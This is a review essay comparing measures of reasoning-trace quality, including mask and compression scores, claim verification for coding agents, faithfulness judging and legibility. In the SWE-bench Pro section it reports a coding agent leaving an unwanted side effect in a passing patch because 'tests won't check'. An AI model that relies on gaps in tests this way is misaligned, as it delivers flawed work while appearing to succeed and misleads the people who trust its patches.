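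**Phi-4-reasoning-plus** is about as efficient as EXAONE-Deep-32B but fails differently. 21 per cent of its runs are truncated, and when it finishes it is right 58 per cent of the time, the same as the reference model. This suggests that a shorter style could raise its accuracy, but the truncated runs are probably on harder puzzles, so the model might be right less often on those even with a larger budget.

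Its excerpt shows both wasted text and correct reasoning. After its long review of Alexander's underwear, the model correctly rejects update 58. It then handles update 59 much faster, noting that Alexander's hat is green instead of blue and his underwear gray instead of black.

### Is quoting an update waste?

The quotation of update 59 is 62 words long, including the number, and the check that follows is 24 words long. If the quotation is exact, the copying mask removes all of it. Nearly all of the check counts as signal, so the passage's signal fraction is about a quarter.

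The check is necessary because no update includes the name of the person it affects, so Kaiser and colleagues count conditions in the workload even for updates that turn out to be hay. The generator's settings imply about 325 conditions in an average puzzle, out of a total workload of about 490, so checks make up about two thirds of the work.

The workload overstates the number of checks a solver needs. It counts all six conditions in update 59, but a solver can stop as soon as one fails, and here the first one does. This makes little difference to comparisons between models. Kaiser and colleagues tried a definition that leaves out the checks on hay, and it ranked the models by overhead almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998.

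Even so, the model did not need to quote the update. It could have written the six words "59: hat is green, so no". Quoting also becomes impractical in long puzzles. With 250 updates as long as update 59, the prompt would contain more than 15,000 words, and a model that treated every update this way would write another 21,500. Together, the prompt and output would exceed the token budget before the model reached the end.

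A quotation may still help the model make the check correctly. Placing the conditions right before the comparison could make them easier to use, as in the experiments where models recited a passage before answering. Fang and colleagues also conclude that copying is not harmful in itself. In CogniLoad, the masks and the workload don't show whether quoting helps, since neither measures what would happen if the model did not quote. A direct test would be to prevent a model from copying long passages of the prompt and see whether it still got the checks right.

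Verification in general poses a similar difficulty. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) represents a trace as a graph of claims and separates the claims that support the solution from those that check it. Longer traces had more checking relative to solving (correlation 0.53). Efficiency correlated only moderately with the accuracy of the claims (0.33), since a model can make many correct claims that the solution does not need. On CogniLoad, supporting claims would be hard to separate from checking claims. For example, "Update 59 does not apply to Alexander" looks like a side check, but the final answer depends on it.

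The same problem affects Kaiser and colleagues' estimate of how much text comes after the answer. For each correct run, they found the earliest point at which their scoring program would have extracted the right answer. On CogniLoad, the median share of text after that point was 92 per cent, compared with zero on GSM8K, ProofWriter and ZebraLogic. Stopping every correct run at that point would raise the median model's efficiency by 30 per cent.

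Kaiser and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because a real model does not have the answer key. For CogniLoad, the bound is probably very loose. The right value may appear early in a trace only because the person had it at the start or after the second update. A model that stopped there would be right by luck, and the "wasted" text that follows may include checks confirming that the value did not change again.

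### Masks and compression compared

The February version also compared the mask score with a compression-based score and found a correlation of 0.64. The two scores are clearly related, but many models could still rank differently on one than on the other.

On the 60-token trace, a compressor given only the trace would save space mainly on the second copy of the repeated line. Without the prompt, it would treat the quotation as new text, and it would treat the ungrounded remarks like the reasoning. If ordinary text did not compress at all, the score would be 50/60, or 0.83, compared with 0.25 for the masks.

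Ordinary text compresses, so actual compression scores are much lower. For the same twelve models, the compression version of $q_{\text{trace}}$ ranges from 0.052 to 0.255. A value of 0.25 is close to the best in the study on the compression scale but below the middle of the range on the other. Both scales use the same symbol, so anyone comparing values from different versions of the paper has to check which scale each value is on.

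The compression score also correlates less strongly with accuracy. The same calculation with the published compression scores gives a rank correlation of 0.34, which falls to 0.14 without the small DeepSeek model, which is last on both measures. Phi-4-mini-reasoning has the third-highest compression score, 0.231, but is only 26 per cent accurate, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 0.166 and is 51 per cent accurate. The masks may correlate more strongly because they also take account of task material and copying. But with only twelve models, the difference between 0.64 and 0.34 could easily be due to chance.

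### The May 2026 revision

Measures of trace quality came late in this line of work. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, an earlier abstract based on 15 models, already measures correct answers per 1,000 tokens and splits this measure into "context robustness, logic robustness, and token appetite", but it has no term for the contents of the trace. The February version added the masks. In May, Kaiser and colleagues replaced them in the main text with the compression ratio $\sigma_c$, which took the place of the signal fraction $\sigma$ in otherwise unchanged equations.

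They describe the score as an optional measure of redundancy and density, to be reported "not as semantic trace-quality measures". They note that a high-scoring trace can be wrong and a low-scoring one can contain useful reasoning. Their main conclusions about efficiency rely only on correct answers, truncation and token counts, which are available even for models with hidden traces.

Compression works without a task ontology. Kaiser and colleagues point out in the appendix that it also gives the same result every time and requires no human labels. These are good reasons to use compression, but they do not explain why the masks were dropped.

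The score does not carry over well from one benchmark to another. The table gives rank correlations between CogniLoad and the other three benchmarks for the ten models with visible traces on all four.

| Compared with CogniLoad | $E_0$ | Signal tokens per unit of work | $q_{\text{trace}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.15 |
| ProofWriter | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

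With ten models, none of the correlations for $q_{\text{trace}}$ is distinguishable from zero. Kaiser and colleagues therefore treat $q_{\text{trace}}$ as a diagnostic for a single benchmark, not as a stable trait of a model. The lack of a clear correlation may be partly because compression ratios depend on length, and a GSM8K problem usually needs a much shorter trace than a CogniLoad puzzle. A model that loops only on long tasks would also show no looping on GSM8K.

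The signal overhead also uses compression, but it carries over between benchmarks much better, probably because it mostly reflects length. Among the twelve models on CogniLoad, total overhead varies by a factor of six, while the average compression ratio varies by less than a factor of two. A model that writes a lot on one benchmark tends to write a lot on the others, and compressing its text does little to change this.

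To compare overhead across benchmarks, Kaiser and colleagues used a measure of workload that did not require counting task-specific items such as hats or proof steps. For each problem, they took the length of the answer from the most efficient model that solved it. On CogniLoad, this measure ranked models by overhead almost exactly as the count of conditions and changes did, with a correlation of 0.98. But the measure depends on which models are in the comparison. One model supplied the answer length for 90 per cent of the CogniLoad puzzles, and removing the three most efficient models lowered the agreement with the original ranking to 0.77.

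With this workload, overhead and efficiency were more consistent across benchmarks than accuracy. For the 14 open models tested on all four benchmarks, the median pairwise correlation was 0.73 for overhead, 0.64 for efficiency and 0.34 for accuracy. These estimates are very uncertain. For example, the correlation between efficiency on CogniLoad and on ZebraLogic is 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.94.

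The revision keeps n-gram matching as a check on truncated runs. Kaiser and colleagues measured repeated 4-grams and also how much of the last stretch of each run overlapped with the prompt. This overlap averaged 78 per cent on CogniLoad, 56 per cent on ZebraLogic, 18 per cent on GSM8K and 14 per cent on ProofWriter. If it is also based on short n-grams, CogniLoad's stock phrases must account for some of the 78 per cent. Even so, that figure is well above the 50 per cent for repetition, so many of these runs probably ended in text that came from the prompt but had not yet been repeated. The compression score would count much of that text as new.

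## Checking the claims in a trace against evidence

The masks give "the hat is black" and "the hat is not black" the same label. To tell a true statement from a false one, a program has to identify what the trace claims and compare it with evidence. Several recent methods split the text into single claims, link each one to a quoted passage, and classify the claim as supported, refuted or unresolved.

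### Turning sentences into claims

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a method for splitting text into claims, one sentence at a time. A language model first decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable. If it does, the model rewrites the sentence to make sense on its own, notes how its parts are related, and splits it into the smallest factual units. The model also sees the original question and two sentences on either side to help with the rewriting.

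For example, Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote that rule 8 "changed it to gray", a remark that anchored matching missed. It would become the claim "Rule 8 changed Alexander's underwear to gray", which a judge can check against the puzzle. "Wait, but let me check" would produce no claim.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the reasoning model itself writes its trace as a list of claims, each with the labels of the passages that support it and, optionally, a confidence. A separate verifier marks each claim as entailed, contradicted, not in the context or unverifiable. Only verified claims go into the final answer.

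A citation may add nothing, because some claims are believable without it. The method therefore blanks out the cited passages and asks the verifier again. Let $o$ be the model's stated confidence, $p_1$ the verifier's probability that the claim holds given the full context, and $p_0$ its probability with the cited passages removed. The test compares

$$\text{required}=\mathrm{KL}(o\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \text{observed}=\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)$$

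where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability is from another. Suppose the verifier's probability is 50 per cent without the passages and 80 per cent with them. The evidence then provides 0.28 bits. A stated confidence of 95 per cent requires 0.71 bits, so the claim fails, while a confidence of 75 per cent requires only 0.19.

### Four coding models on SWE-bench Pro

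In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (October 2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked the claims of coding agents, which are language models that can run commands in a code repository. The benchmark SWE-bench Pro gives an agent a description of a change to make, and tests check whether its patch (the set of edits it submits) works. Wang and colleagues ran four open-weight models on the same 100 tasks with the same agent program, producing 400 trajectories, which are full records of the reasoning, commands and outputs. They chose tasks on which all four models submitted a patch, so the data contain no unfinished runs.

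They define task-grounded reasoning as the part of a trace that makes task-relevant claims that can be proved true or false using authoritative sources. These sources are the task statement, the original repository, and outside references such as library documentation. A false claim still counts as task-grounded. Plans, open questions, navigation, test results and claims about the agent's own edits do not count. The table gives the four types of claim, with shortened examples.

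| Claim about | Example | Share of claims | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original code | A library's `type` parameter expects a function that converts a string | 43.9% | 13.5% |
| What the task requires | The parser must raise an error when there is no command | 31.9% | 5.5% |
| How a fix would work | Searching in reverse order gives the newest value precedence | 22.0% | 14.7% |
| Where the code falls short | The `run` method discards a result that it should return | 2.3% | about 11% |

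OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna extracted the claims from one step of a trajectory at a time, without access to the reference solution or the test results. For each claim, it returned a restatement, a type and a word-for-word quotation from the trace. A program checked the quotation against the trace and repeated the request once if the two did not match.

Two of the researchers then checked 300 steps containing 2,149 claims. They accepted 93.3 per cent, found that 2.9 per cent did not meet the definition, and gave 3.8 per cent a different type. On ten steps that both annotated independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.937, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they checked only claims that the model extracted, so the check does not measure how many claims the model missed.

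A second agent, also using GPT-5.6-Luna, judged the claims. It had a fresh copy of the original repository, could run code and read library documentation, and had to record the excerpts it relied on. Its instructions depended on the type of claim. For a proposed fix, it looked for a counterexample, and for a requirement, it looked for an input on which the claimed and actual requirements would give different results.

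The agent found 81.8 per cent of the 76,537 claims supported and 11.2 per cent refuted, and left 7.1 per cent unresolved. The researchers checked 896 of the refutations and confirmed 773, or 86.3 per cent. Applying that rate to all the refuted claims gives an estimate that 9.6 per cent of all claims are faulty. This is a lower bound because the researchers did not look for false claims that the agent had accepted.

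### How much of the trace makes claims

An average trajectory has 24,784 trace tokens and contains 191 claims. The quoted text of these claims covers 4,593 tokens, or 18.5 per cent of the total, at about 24 tokens per claim. The rest of the text is for planning edits, navigating the repository or tracking progress.

The table compares the models. The last three columns use totals, ratios and differences that Wang and colleagues published, so some values are approximate.

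| Model | Tasks solved | Trace tokens per run | Share in claims | Claims per run | Refuted per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 12,200 | 21% | 135 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 64 | 46,200 | 14% | 285 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 44 | 8,900 | 32% | 120 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61 | 31,900 | 20% | 226 | 27 |

The newer model in each family writes almost four times as much as its predecessor but makes only about twice as many claims. It also solves more tasks but makes more faulty claims. Qwen3.8 makes more faulty claims partly because it reasons much more about how the existing code behaves, which is easy to get wrong. With Qwen3.6's error rate on each type of claim, its overall error rate would still have been 11.7 per cent, close to its actual 12.0 per cent.

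Only 11.3 per cent of the confirmed faulty claims refer to a wrong or nonexistent object, while 53.3 per cent misstate what the right object does or must do. In one run, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a `validate` method to a group of settings and claimed that the program would call it when loading them. The program validates only top-level sections, so it never calls the method. A parser that looked up names in the repository would catch at most about one in nine of the faulty claims.

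### Why 18.5 per cent cannot be compared with CogniLoad coverage

Kaiser and colleagues' February paper, *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, reports grounded-span coverage of 54 to 78 per cent on CogniLoad. This does not mean that puzzle solvers keep to the subject three or four times as much as coding agents.

Claim extraction identifies statements that could be true or false, while anchored matching identifies sentences by the words they contain. "Let me look at Brent's purple gloves again" counts under anchored matching but is not a claim, because it asserts nothing. Claim extraction also finds sentences that anchored matching misses, such as "So this rule does not apply to him".

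The two methods also mark different amounts of text. An anchored value marks up to 13 words regardless of their content, whereas a claim marks only the passage that the extracting model quoted. If that model quoted whole sentences instead of clauses, the 18.5 per cent would rise even if it found no more claims. The average for CogniLoad coverage also weights every trace equally, while the coding figure gives longer traces more weight.

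Finally, a CogniLoad solver has little to write about except people, clothes and places. A coding agent also has to find files, make edits and run tests, and Wang and colleagues exclude text about this work even when it is full of file names. The agent sees the repository's code as command output, which is not part of the trace, whereas a CogniLoad solver often copies the updates into its trace. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to run both methods on the same traces.

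### From faulty claims to wrong patches

A faulty claim is a weak sign that a trajectory will fail. Of the 212 trajectories that solved their task, 205 (96.7 per cent) contained at least one. The two trajectories with the most faulty claims, 128 each, succeeded. Failed trajectories averaged 25.2 faulty claims, compared with 17.9 for successful ones, mainly because they contained more claims of every kind.

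Faulty claims do no harm if the agent notices the mistake in time or if the patch does not depend on them. Qwen3.8 assumed that a version-number class would treat 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, but corrected this after a check failed. Some patches that passed are still doubtful. In one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left an unwanted side effect because "tests won't check".

Two of the researchers divided the 188 failed trajectories between them and looked for "key" claims. A faulty claim is key if correcting it would have given the agent a chance to avoid a defect. The researchers repaired each patch by hand until it passed the tests, then read the whole trace for faulty claims related to the defects they had repaired. They found 182 key claims in 127 trajectories, or about one for every 26 faulty claims that the judging agent had found in the failed runs.

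One task required the agent to reserve certain tags for privileged users. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's trace includes the question of whether the check should be case-sensitive, followed by the answer "Probably exact." But the program converts tags to lower case before storing them, so with an exact check, an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

The standard of "a chance to avoid" the defect is easy to meet, and the person applying it already knew the repair. But *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, also finds that false beliefs cause many failures. It classifies 57.9 per cent of decisive errors as epistemic, meaning that the agent misused available information, and 32.8 per cent as a lack of competence. False premises were the most common single trigger, at 30.7 per cent.

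Wang and colleagues found no key claim in the other 61 failed trajectories. Some of the defects in these trajectories arose during editing, and checking claims cannot catch mistakes like the one Qwen3.6 made when it wrote a change file by hand. It declared 77 lines in the header instead of 81, which cut off the end of the submitted file.

### Correcting a claim before submission

Wang and colleagues then replayed each failed run until just before submission, sent the agent a message correcting one key claim, and let it revise the patch.

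| Model | Failed runs | Runs with a key claim | Key claims | Linked defect fixed | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57 | 44 | 61 | 47 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36 | 24 | 34 | 34 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56 | 32 | 47 | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39 | 27 | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| All | 188 | 127 | 182 | 162 | 21 |

The agents fixed the linked defect in 89.0 per cent of cases. The median revision was 13 lines, compared with 101 for the original patches. Far fewer of the corrections solved the task, because other defects remained or the tests did not cover the repaired behaviour. Correcting all the key claims in a run at once solved 22 of the 188 failed tasks, which would raise the average success rate from 53.0 to 58.5 per cent.

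Wang and colleagues conclude that the claims caused the defects, but a safer conclusion is that the agents lacked a particular fact and could use it once they had it. The correction came from someone who had already repaired the patch, so it might have helped even if the agent had never written the false claim. A useful control would be to send equally specific hints about defects that have no matching claim in the trace. Correcting the claim at the step where it first appeared would be a more direct test, but the researchers avoided this because the new patch might have been too different from the original to compare.

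### Judging steps against supplied documents

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) judge each whole step of a model's reasoning about texts supplied with the question. A step is faithful only if the texts support every claim it introduces, either directly or by valid deduction. Unlike in the coding study, outside knowledge does not count as support, even when it is true. When answering a question about a footballer's club, Qwen3.5-27B correctly stated that Bromma is a district of Stockholm and then named the right airport. Bromma's location was not in the texts, so the annotators marked the step unfaithful.

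Ten models wrote 160,000 traces for questions from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, while ReClor and LogiQA contain logic questions from exams. Three language models judged every step, and all three agreed on 79.2 per cent of them. Pham and colleagues built their test set from traces on which the judges disagreed, and had people label its 437 traces and 2,044 steps. The annotators agreed well on which steps were faithful, with a kappa of 0.82.

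The annotators marked 29 per cent of steps as unfaithful in LogiQA, 31 per cent in ReClor, 44 per cent in MuSiQue and 49 per cent in 2WikiMultiHopQA. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 per cent still reached the right answer. These rates come from disputed traces, so ordinary ones may contain fewer errors.

Some traces reached the right answer after correcting an earlier step. One question gave the principle that selling an item you know to be defective, while calling it sound, is fraud. Qwen3-8B first classified a bicycle sale as fraud even though the seller knew very little about the bicycle, then corrected this in the next step because the principle requires knowledge of the defect. The earlier step is still unfaithful, although the trace as a whole handles the problem well.

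Pham and colleagues also used faithfulness as a training reward. When they rewarded the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only for its answers, its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised the score to 74.6 and slightly improved the answers. Part of the gain in faithfulness may come from the model learning what the judges accept, because Qwen3.5-27B, which gave these scores, also helped label the reward model's training data. The improvement in answers is stronger evidence that the added reward helped, because the answer scores don't depend on a judge.

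### Grounded answers that are wrong

*AgentLTL* uses a rule instead of the judge and checks only the final answer. In its grounding study, three models had to find the file that defines a given function or class, with ten questions for each of 16 Python repositories. An answer is grounded if every file path, function and identifier in it matches something in a file that the agent opened. A strict version of the prompt told the models to refuse if they could not find the answer in what they had read. The table shows the results for 1,917 traces.

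| Model | Prompt | Grounded, correct | Grounded, incorrect | Ungrounded, correct | Ungrounded, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Default | 3.4% | 48.4% | 7.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Default | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3% | 3.4% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Default | 0.0% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
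| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% | 42.2% |

Grounding was a poor guide to correctness. With the default prompt, 93 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's grounded answers were wrong, compared with 84 per cent of its ungrounded ones. Often the model had opened the file it named, but the function was somewhere else. The rule rejected every answer from Qwen3.5-397B, right or wrong. It rejects an answer if even one name is unmatched, so long answers are more likely to fail. One answer failed even though 53 of its 76 names matched.

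The strict prompt produced more grounded answers, but many were refusals, which count as grounded because they contain no names to check. Refusals made up 91.7 per cent of the grounded answers from Qwen3.5-397B and 71.4 per cent of those from Gemma.

*AgentLTL* suggests that the models gave correct but ungrounded answers from memory, because accuracy fell from 52 to 24 per cent as repositories became less popular. But its appendix reports 52 per cent for the least popular repositories and 24 per cent for the most popular. If the appendix is right, the figures are evidence against the memory explanation, and the popular repositories may have been harder to search.

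### What judging costs and where judges go wrong

*AgentLTL*'s rule takes almost no computation to run, while the language-model judge used for comparison needed five calls per trace. The coding study needed far more computation, starting with at least 28,001 extraction requests, one for each step. About 11,400 steps contained claims, and each run of the judging agent handled one type of claim from one step, so judging took at least that many runs at the model's maximum reasoning effort. The researchers also had to repair 188 patches by hand. On CogniLoad, the generator's record could replace the judge for many claims, which would then need a language model only for extraction.

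About one in seven of the claims the agent refuted was not faulty, and the agent failed to refute 32 of the 182 key claims. Using the same model for extraction and judging adds another risk, because the judge may accept a misreading made during extraction.

On GRACE's difficult test set, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 81.5 for finding unfaithful steps, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.8. Naming the type of error was harder, and Gemini's score fell to 72.1. Scores also depended heavily on the prompt, and no single prompt was best for every judge. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 when it had a list of error types and judged the whole trace at once, 68.8 without the list, and 67.3 when it judged one step at a time. Judging one step at a time slightly improved Qwen3.5-27B's score, from 74.6 to 75.6.

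A judge may also use information that it is supposed to ignore. *AgentLTL*'s judge had to decide whether the trace supported an answer, but it may have rejected some answers based on outside information about where functions are located in popular libraries. It accepted 6.4 per cent of answers as grounded, while the rule accepted 20.9 per cent. The two agreed on 77.6 per cent of traces, mostly because both rejected most answers, and their kappa was only 0.09.

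Even with a perfect judge, a developer would still have to decide which errors matter. If the developer sent a coding agent every refuted claim from a failed run, the agent would receive about 25 corrections, and typically only one would concern a defect in its patch. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest checking only the claims that the final patch relies on, which would also reduce the cost.

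## Whether surface scores track the quality of reasoning

Checking claims one by one is slow and expensive, so a cheap surface score would be worth having if it usually led to the same verdict. Four kinds of evidence could show that it does:

- **Human agreement.** People who have not seen the score label the same passages or traces, and their labels match it.
- **Damage.** Someone deliberately spoils a good trace, and the score falls further as the damage gets worse.
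- **Prediction.** Among attempts of similar length at the same problem, those with better scores are more often correct. Hard problems tend to produce long traces, repetition and wrong answers all at once, so a raw correlation between repetition and error shows very little.
- **Stability.** Models keep roughly the same ranking when the researcher changes a window or threshold within reason.

### What the February paper reports for its masks

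*Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Kaiser et al., February 2026) does not compare its scores with human labels or test them on damaged traces. It gives reasons for its mask settings but does not vary them. The reasons given are that a six-token window is about one clause, 8-grams are long enough to exclude phrases like "let me think", and 12-grams are long enough that a chance match with the prompt is unlikely. The reason for 8-grams would justify 4-grams equally well, since "let me think" is only three words.

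Kaiser and colleagues did run this kind of check on other parts of their method, such as the definition of workload. When they counted characters instead of tokens, no model moved more than one place in the efficiency ranking. They could have rerun the masks with a window of 3 or 12 just as easily.

The paper's main evidence for the masks is that their score agrees with the compression score. Both put the small DeepSeek model last, and the paper says this validates both as detectors of collapsed text. But that model's loops are obvious to any reader, and the other eleven models are harder to judge.

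When the two scores disagree, the published figures do not always support the explanation given. GLM-4.5-air had the highest compression score (0.30) but a mask score of only 0.42, and Kaiser and colleagues describe its text as "novel, less grounded". Yet its grounded-span coverage was 0.75, higher than the reference model's 0.74. Most of its missing signal must therefore be grounded text that the program marked as repeated or copied.

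The paper also does not test whether cleaner traces are more often right on the same puzzle. Its per-model averages are a poor substitute, because two models can have very different mask scores and be equally accurate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Phi-4-reasoning were both right in 58 per cent of finished runs, but their mask scores were 0.54 and 0.28 respectively.

A proper test could use the existing traces. Ten of the twelve models attempted the same 14,000 puzzles, so a regression could compare right and wrong traces for each puzzle while adjusting for model and trace length.

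### Failed steps predict errors better than length

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for other measures. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. They then subtracted each question's average from every measure and from correctness, leaving only differences between attempts at the same question.

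They compared three measures. Length is the number of characters. The review ratio is the share of text that checks, restates or goes back over earlier material without making progress, as labelled by a language model. The failed-step fraction comes from a graph of the trace, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet draws with one node per step, marking the abandoned attempts:

$$\text{failed-step fraction}=\frac{\text{failed steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

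"Failed" means abandoned, not incorrect. A trace can have no failed steps and still reach a wrong answer.

A lower failed-step fraction correlated with more correct answers for all ten models on both sets of questions. Shorter traces and less review also correlated with correct answers for most models, but less consistently. In mathematics, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right more often when it reviewed more.

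The review ratio is the closest of the three to a repetition mask, because it counts restating as well as checking. Its results give some support, depending on the model, to the idea that going over old material is a bad sign. Feng and colleagues also found no consistent pattern when they compared the models' averages, and they warn that differences in writing style can bias such comparisons. The published $q_{\text{trace}}$ values are all model averages too.

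The failed-step fraction passes only part of the prediction test. The analysis holds the question fixed but examines each measure separately, so it does not show how much the fraction improves prediction once length is known. The review labels agreed with the researchers' own labels for about 90 per cent of the text in 30 traces, but nobody compared Claude's failed-step labels with human ones.

Feng and colleagues also used each measure to choose one answer from 64 attempts. On the 2025 AIME problems, choosing the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 per cent over a random choice. Choosing by length or review ratio also helped most models. But on 180 older competition problems, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero. They suspect that Qwen's training included these problems.

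Next they edited 240 traces that ended in wrong answers. They cut each trace off after a failed branch, then let the model continue eight times with the branch left in, removed, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch left in | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
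| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias what the model writes next. This is plausible, but every trace in the experiment had already gone wrong, so removing *any* late passage might have helped by giving the model a fresh start. Removing an equally long passage of successful steps would be a useful control.

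### Repetition on right and wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, tested repetition directly by reanalysing traces from six open reasoning models on two kinds of task. H-ARC has visual puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another, and Cortes has yes-or-no questions about relations. The analysis compares right and wrong answers while adjusting for the model, the number of words in the trace and the problem itself, which controls for difficulty.

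On Cortes, the rate of repeated 5-grams was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces than in correct ones, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 10 points. On H-ARC, it was 1.6 points lower in wrong traces, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Wrong H-ARC traces contained 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters.

The Cortes result is less precise than it looks because each model got only five to eight questions wrong, out of 348 answers in total. Each model also attempted each question only once, so the study could not compare a model's good and bad attempts at the same question. On H-ARC, models may need to write out rows of coloured cells, which would produce repeated 5-grams in both good and bad traces. CogniLoad's stock phrases could also hide a difference between good and bad traces.

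### A score based on the structure of the argument

Repetition and length say little about how the steps of an argument fit together. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* measures this with a score called reasoning flow efficiency, $\eta$, calculated from a graph of the claims in a trace. Imagine starting at a random claim that does not depend on any other, then following random links from premise to conclusion until there are none left. Some claims will get more visits than others on average. If $H$ is the entropy of these visits, which is high when they are spread out, then

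$$\eta=\frac{\log|V|-H}{\log|V|-\log|C^*|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the trace and $|C^*|$ is the smallest number needed to state the solution.

Suppose a trace has 100 claims and the solution needs 10. If the visits are spread evenly over all 100 claims, $\eta$ is 0. If they are spread evenly over 50, it is 0.30, and over just 10, it is 1. In one example, Qwen3 235B solved the same puzzle twice, with an $\eta$ of 0.059 in one trace and 0.362 in the other, although both traces would get the same score for accuracy.

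On 21 types of grid puzzle, $\eta$ had almost no correlation with token count (−0.05). It rose with the share of claims that supported the solution (0.55), and the first error tended to come later in traces with a higher $\eta$ (0.28). A program checks the claims against the puzzle, which makes these results more reliable than a judge's opinion would be.

The modest correlations of $\eta$ with correct claims and late errors are better evidence that it tracks reasoning quality than the fact that it is unrelated to length. That fact shows that $\eta$ measures something other than length, but it would also be true of a random number. A poster on the study gives a correlation of −0.33 between $\eta$ and the number of claims in the graph, so $\eta$ is not independent of how much a model claims.

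$\eta$ was higher in traces that restated each claim more often (correlation 0.27), which is a problem for repetition masks. The graph merges many restatements into the first occurrence, so the correlation does not arise simply because $\eta$ rewards repetition. Models may often restate a result because they are about to use it.

### Legibility measures disagree

A trace can also be useful to a reader other than the model that wrote it. In *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured length, redundancy and backtracking in about 90,000 traces from twelve open reasoning models. They also measured how much a trace helps a weaker model, which they call transfer utility.

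To measure transfer utility, they gave a small "student" model the opening of a correct trace and let it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer openings. If $f(k)$ is the student's accuracy after $k$ of the trace's $m$ steps, then

$$\text{first-order transfer utility}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}f(k)$$

A trace scores well if the student succeeds early and keeps succeeding. A second-order measure captures how evenly the points at which students first succeed are spread, so a trace can't score well on every measure just by stating the answer in its first line.

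The table shows how five of the models ranked among the twelve on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and word puzzles, where 1 is best.

| Model | Accuracy | Short traces | Low redundancy | First-order transfer | Second-order transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% | 5 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 11 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68% | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 51% | 12 | 8 | 2 | 11 |
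| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 49% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

The least accurate model was best on redundancy and first-order transfer but last on second-order transfer. Across all twelve models, the published ranks for the two kinds of transfer correlate at −0.68. These measures of "legibility" therefore don't all capture the same quality, and a researcher could make almost any of these models look good by choosing the right measure.

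A later version, which replaces the word puzzles with law-school admission questions, reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2 are exceptions, since both are accurate and help students. Their traces are among the longest, and longer traces generally transferred better (correlation 0.68).

Some of the negative correlation with accuracy may come from the choice of problems. Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer only on problems that the teacher answered correctly. A weak teacher's correct answers are mostly to easy problems, which a student is more likely to solve whatever the trace contains. Ranking the models on problems that all twelve solved would remove the weak teachers' advantage. Roytburg and colleagues have a set of 1,761 such problems. They used it to compare transfer with the scores of reward models, which developers use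 to grade outputs during training. On individual traces, the correlation between transfer and reward-model score was close to zero.

They also tested whether transfer predicts how well a weak model can spot wrong answers. A larger model inserted an error into each trace and carried it through to the conclusion, keeping the length within 15 per cent of the original. On mathematics, the correlation between the teacher's transfer score and a small monitor's precision (the share of its warnings that were right) was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. On the science questions, the same adjustment lowered the correlation from 0.77 to −0.09, so transfer looked like a good predictor there only when length was ignored.

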